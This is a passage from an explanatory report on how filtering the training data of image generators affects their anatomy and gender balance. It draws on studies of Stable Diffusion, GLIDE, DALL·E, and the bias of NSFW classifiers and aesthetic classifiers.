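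Standard measures are unreliable for pictures of human bodies. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images*, argue that FID is not fine-grained enough to detect extra limbs or missing fingers. They built a detector for such errors and found them in nearly half of the pictures of people from four popular models. Andreou, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *BodyMetric*, show that ImageReward and similar measures can score a picture with an unrealistic body above one with a realistic body. A filter could therefore make a model worse at drawing people without changing any of the scores in *No Safe Dose* much.

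### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024, and the distorted bodies it generated revived the dispute about filtering. The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3* notes that the model had particular trouble with people lying on grass.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), Stability AI's technical paper on the model family, confirms that the company filtered out sexual content before training. But the company also removed near-duplicates and images with low aesthetic scores, and either step could have made some poses rarer in the training data. For example, a snapshot of someone lying on a lawn might fail an aesthetic filter more easily than a filter for explicit images.

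Stability AI's own explanation is compatible with all of these causes. In its *License Update*, the company acknowledged problems with "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set", but did not explain why they were rare. It also said its pre-release tests had found the model better than SDXL in most cases, so those tests evidently missed the problem or gave it little weight.

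Justin Maier, the founder of Civitai, blamed the poor anatomy on Stability AI's concern for "safety", by which he meant its own legal safety. He had earlier also blamed filtering for poor anatomy in SDXL, although Kamachee and colleagues infer that SDXL trained on explicit images. Both claims are guesses, and Maier had a commercial interest in models that can generate explicit content. The cause was never established. 404 Media could not confirm that the filter was responsible, and Stability AI did not answer its questions.

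### Filters aimed at people

Some developers and researchers have filtered out images of people instead of explicit images. OpenAI did so for the public version of its GLIDE model, and *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The researchers trained a classifier on several thousand hand-labelled images and set its threshold to miss fewer than 1% of the images with people. They checked 1,024 images and found none with people that it had missed. They then tried to make the finished model draw people, but it never produced a recognisable one.

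This result is much clearer than any for explicit images, probably in part because a model trained without pictures of people has learned few harmless parts that it could combine into one. Removing pictures of people also makes a model much less useful than removing explicit images does, since most users want to draw people.

The filtered GLIDE model also drew orange triangles and recycling symbols less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset, and it had more trouble with unusual combinations such as a hedgehog using a calculator. Nichol and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset caused these weaknesses. But OpenAI had also collected the filtered model's training images separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from filtering.

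A narrower option, one of the two Mostaque named, is to remove only images of children. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 ways of detecting children. The best combined a model that answers questions about images with a search for words such as "toddler" in the captions. On a hand-labelled sample of pictures of people, it found 93.9% of the pictures that included children and wrongly flagged 35.0% of the others.

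The researchers used this detector on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and estimated how many pictures of children it left behind:

| Step | Calculation | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the set | | 2,267,817 |
| With people | 41.9% of the set | about 950,000 |
| With children | 16.9% of those with people | about 161,000 |
| Missed by the detector | 6.1% of those with children | about 9,800 |

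The filter removed 27.2% of the set, or about 617,000 images. At most about 151,000 of these showed children, so it removed roughly three other images for each one that did. On a second dataset, LAION-Face, which has 34.3 million images with human faces, the same detector did worse and left in an estimated 519,000 pictures of children.

For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers tested whether the resulting models could generate pictures of a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for abuse material. Filtering made these pictures harder to generate but did not prevent them, and it gave no lasting protection to models whose weights are public. The stand-in is imperfect because it involves only clothed children with visible faces.

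Creţu and colleagues also examined what else changed. A general measure of image quality showed no significant difference in most comparisons. They then generated 50 pictures each for "woman", "mother" and "playground" with every model and asked people to rate them:

| Prompt | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| "playground" | no clear change | harder to generate |
| "mother" | looked older | looked older, more often a painting or other stylised picture |
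| "woman" | no clear change | more often stylised |

The result for playgrounds probably depends on what each dataset contained. Every picture in LAION-Face includes a face, and the faces in a playground are mostly children's, so the filter removed most of the playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's images show no people, so enough empty playgrounds remained for the model to learn from. In some cases mothers became easier to generate, perhaps because the remaining pictures showed them without children, a simpler concept to learn.

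Using a more precise detector, which produced fewer false positives, did not reliably solve the problem. The LAION-Face model no longer drew older mothers or more stylised women, but the CC3M model now generated fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. The researchers expect larger datasets to make the affected subjects easier to generate, because more examples would remain after filtering. They do not expect size to correct how those subjects look, because a filter that removes some kinds of mothers more often than others distorts datasets of any size.

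## Whose images the filters remove

A filter for explicit images can distort a dataset by removing more pictures of women than of men. Women may appear in sexualised pictures more often, in which case even a perfect classifier would remove more pictures of women. Or the classifier may wrongly flag harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men. A better classifier would fix only the second problem.

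LAION's data shows signs of that imbalance. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-5B's predecessor LAION-400M, reports that searches for words such as "Latina", "Desi" (South Asian) and "nun" kept returning explicit images, although LAION had estimated that such images made up less than 1% of the dataset. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that a fifth of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms.

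### OpenAI's audit for DALL·E 2

In 2022 OpenAI described how it had filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2. The company set the filters' thresholds to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false positives. Like Mostaque, it reasoned that adding something to a trained model is easier than removing it. The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images broke none of its rules.

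To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent content when prompted for it, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI gave no counts for these images and called its early observations anecdotal.

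The filters cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94), or 47.8%. That shift of about two points is far too small to explain the pictures of chief executives.

Even if women made up only 20% of the chief executives in the unfiltered data, their share would still be 18.6% after the average cuts. To reduce it to 2%, the filters would have had to remove 92% of the women while removing only 6% of the men.

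So something else probably contributed. The filters may have removed some kinds of picture at a much higher rate than average, and the word counts miss women whose captions don't include "woman". The model may also have exaggerated a majority already in its training data. OpenAI didn't separate these possibilities, which is difficult to do. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of bias in diffusion models, notes that even the baseline gender bias for "lawyer" in LAION-5B is hard to estimate, because training captions differ from the prompts used to generate pictures.

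### Giving the remaining images different weights

OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its example is a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of the remaining images. Doubling the training loss for every picture of a dog restores the balance, because it has the same effect as including each one twice.

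Real datasets don't divide so neatly, so OpenAI used a second classifier to find the weights:

1. Draw equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. Train the classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset.
3. Divide that by the probability that it came from the filtered dataset, and use the result as the image's training weight.

An image with a probability of 0.8, for instance, gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Applied to the cats and dogs, the method works out like this:

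| | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | Probability of "unfiltered" | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 50% | 66.7% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Dogs | 50% | 33.3% | 0.60 | 1.5 | 50% |

A dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, so that it would learn broad categories rather than the filter's exact rule. A classifier that matched the rule exactly would give every remaining image the same weight, because they all passed the filter.

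With the weights, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%, in opposite directions. (OpenAI's post lists the two words in the wrong order here, so it is unclear which one rose.) After fine-tuning with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found. The method was meant only to undo the bias that a filter adds, and the unfiltered model already favoured men as chief executives.

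Weighting also can't restore a kind of image that the filter removed entirely, because a weight only multiplies the training loss of an image that is still in the dataset. If a filter removed every picture of breastfeeding, for example, higher weights for other pictures of women could restore the count of the word "woman" without teaching the model anything about breastfeeding. Word counts would not show this loss. Creţu and colleagues observed that a model drew older mothers after a developer removed pictures of children, and word counts might not show that change either.

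### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. It said it did this to enlarge the training set and reduce the model's bias against generating women, who were overrepresented in the images that the sexual filter removed. DALL·E 3 also had an output filter, which made looser filtering of the training data less risky.

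OpenAI's change probably addressed the same problem as Stability AI's looser filter for version 2.1, which was that a broad filter removed too many harmless pictures of people. But OpenAI had looked at whose pictures its filter removed, while Stability AI reported only a loss of pictures of people in general.

OpenAI published no figures on how much the looser filters reduced the bias. In early tests, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, young and female when the prompt didn't specify race, age or gender. OpenAI reported similar tendencies in DALL·E 2, so they can't simply be attributed to the looser filters. The company then tuned ChatGPT, which rewrites users' prompts for DALL·E 3, to ask for more varied people, so images from the finished product are little evidence of what the filters did.

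### Harmless pictures that classifiers flag

OpenAI's caption counts don't separate sexualised source images from classifier errors. A test on harmless pictures does, because every flag is then a mistake. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers on about 23,000 pictures of people from two research datasets, GCC and MSCOCO, and treated all the pictures as safe. The classifiers wrongly flagged these shares:

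| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5's output filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN, which doesn't use CLIP | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

LAION's classifier had by far the largest gap between women and men. On GCC, it flagged images of women 28 times as often as images of men. It flagged only one of 11,685 images without people, so it was not simply oversensitive.

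The researchers used a threshold of 0.7. The same classifier would flag at least as many harmless pictures of women at Stable Diffusion 2.0's threshold of 0.1, and at most as many at version 2.1's threshold of 0.98. The rates for LAION-5B may differ, since they differ greatly between GCC and MSCOCO. The tested version of the classifier may also not be the one that produced the punsafe scores. Leu and colleagues say it was trained on about 242,000 images, whereas LAION reported about 682,000.

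Even a gap this large has only a modest effect on the balance between women and men. If a dataset began with equal numbers of harmless pictures of each, the error rates on GCC would reduce women's share to 45%, and those on MSCOCO to 49%. OpenAI's caption counts imply a shift of similar size.

Some of these errors may reflect LAION's broad definition of unsafe, which also covered "sexy" pictures. But Leu and colleagues found that most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. To find out what triggered LAION's classifier, they hid random parts of the pictures and checked how its score changed. Faces affected the score most, particularly women's. In one picture, the classifier responded to a woman's face although the man beside her showed much more skin.

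Perhaps most of the unsafe training examples showed women, so the classifier learned to treat a woman's face as a sign of pornography. The imbalance in the source images would then also contribute to the classifier's errors.

The audit didn't measure how many explicit images each classifier missed, so NSFW-CNN's low error rates don't show that it is the best filter. The results for other groups are less certain. LAION's classifier flagged 8.4% of people with lighter skin in GCC and 1.9% of those with darker skin, but the lighter group was about eight times larger. For age, the paper's table gives 12.3% for people aged 15 to 29 and 1.2% for children. But the paper's conclusion implies that children had the highest or second-highest rate with every classifier, which would fit if 1.2% were a misprint for 12.1%.

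*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) also found gender bias in three classifiers it tested on artistic nudes, and fine-tuning didn't enable them to reliably distinguish art from pornography. Text filters show a similar pattern. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared methods of removing harmful text from training data and found that every method based on rules or classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged content in a sample of 500 sentences.

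Developers still accept false positives in exchange for fewer misses. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset of captioned images, excludes any image that at least one of its classifiers for explicit content flagged. This rule removed 1.19 million images, about 1% of the collection. It also combines the false positives of all the classifiers, so if each tends to wrongly flag images of women, the dataset loses more of those images than it would with any one classifier.

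### Other filters on the same data

Filters that don't target explicit images can also change who appears in a dataset. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP filtering, the caption-matching step that LAION used to build LAION-5B. They applied it to 12.8 million image-text pairs from another web dataset, DataComp's CommonPool, and kept the best-matching 30%. They then used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate the gender of the people in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. There were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from 41% to 38%.

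This is only indirect evidence about filters for explicit images, because DataComp had already applied one to the data the study started with. But it suggests that women could be underrepresented in LAION-5B before anyone filters by punsafe score. Girls and young women passed the CLIP filter more often than males of the same age, but older women passed less often than older men. Captions with words for LGBTQ+ people had particularly low pass rates.

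The aesthetic filter seems to favour women instead. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION classifier that rates how attractive a picture is. Among images that scored at least 4.5, the cut-off for Stable Diffusion 2.0, those scoring 6.5 or more had captions that were more likely to mention women and less likely to mention men or LGBTQ+ people. The audit didn't examine images below 4.5. If the pattern holds there too, the aesthetic filter may have offset part of the loss of women from Stable Diffusion's training data, while favouring pictures of women that the classifier rates as attractive.

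### Bias in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

If the strict filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed many pictures of women, the model might generate fewer images of women. For *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues generated portraits for 146 occupations and captioned them with an image-captioning model. Among captions that mentioned a gender, women's share was 38.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 33.5% for version 2. In the US workforce, women held 47.0% of these jobs on average. DALL·E 2 had the lowest share, 20.0%, although OpenAI had developed its weighting method for that model.

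In an earlier version of the paper, Luccioni and Akiki (2023) called the results "anecdotal evidence" of a trade-off between diversity and safety filtering. They pointed out that version 2 of the model also had a larger training set and further training on images chosen for their looks. The new text encoder is another possible cause.

Other comparisons are less consistent. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, generated 50 pictures for each of ten occupations and ten descriptions such as "emotional person". They measured how far each set was from an even gender split, which can also be expressed as the average share of the more common gender:

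| Prompts | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 91.7% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| Descriptions | 89.1% | 85.7% | 91.1% |

The pictures of occupations became more one-sided in version 2.1, while those of descriptions became less one-sided. For "CEO", the share of men fell from 98.0% to 90.7%, the opposite of what OpenAI saw with GLIDE. With so few pictures, though, the difference amounts to about three women. The share of CEOs who looked white changed much more, rising from 55.1% to 90.7%.

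None of these studies isolates the effect of the 2.0 filter. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) comes closest, by comparing versions 2.0 and 2.1, which share a text encoder. The researchers generated pictures from prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a person, a woman or a man. In versions 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, the pictures of a "person" looked more like those of a man than those of a woman.

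The gap in similarity between men and women, measured with CLIP, was 0.020 in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 0.015 in 2.1, which would be expected if the strict filter had added bias. But when measured with DINO, another image-recognition model, the gap grew from 0.036 to 0.039. Version 2.1 also had extra training, which complicates the comparison. A proper test would need a matched pair of Stable Diffusion models, like OpenAI's two GLIDE models.
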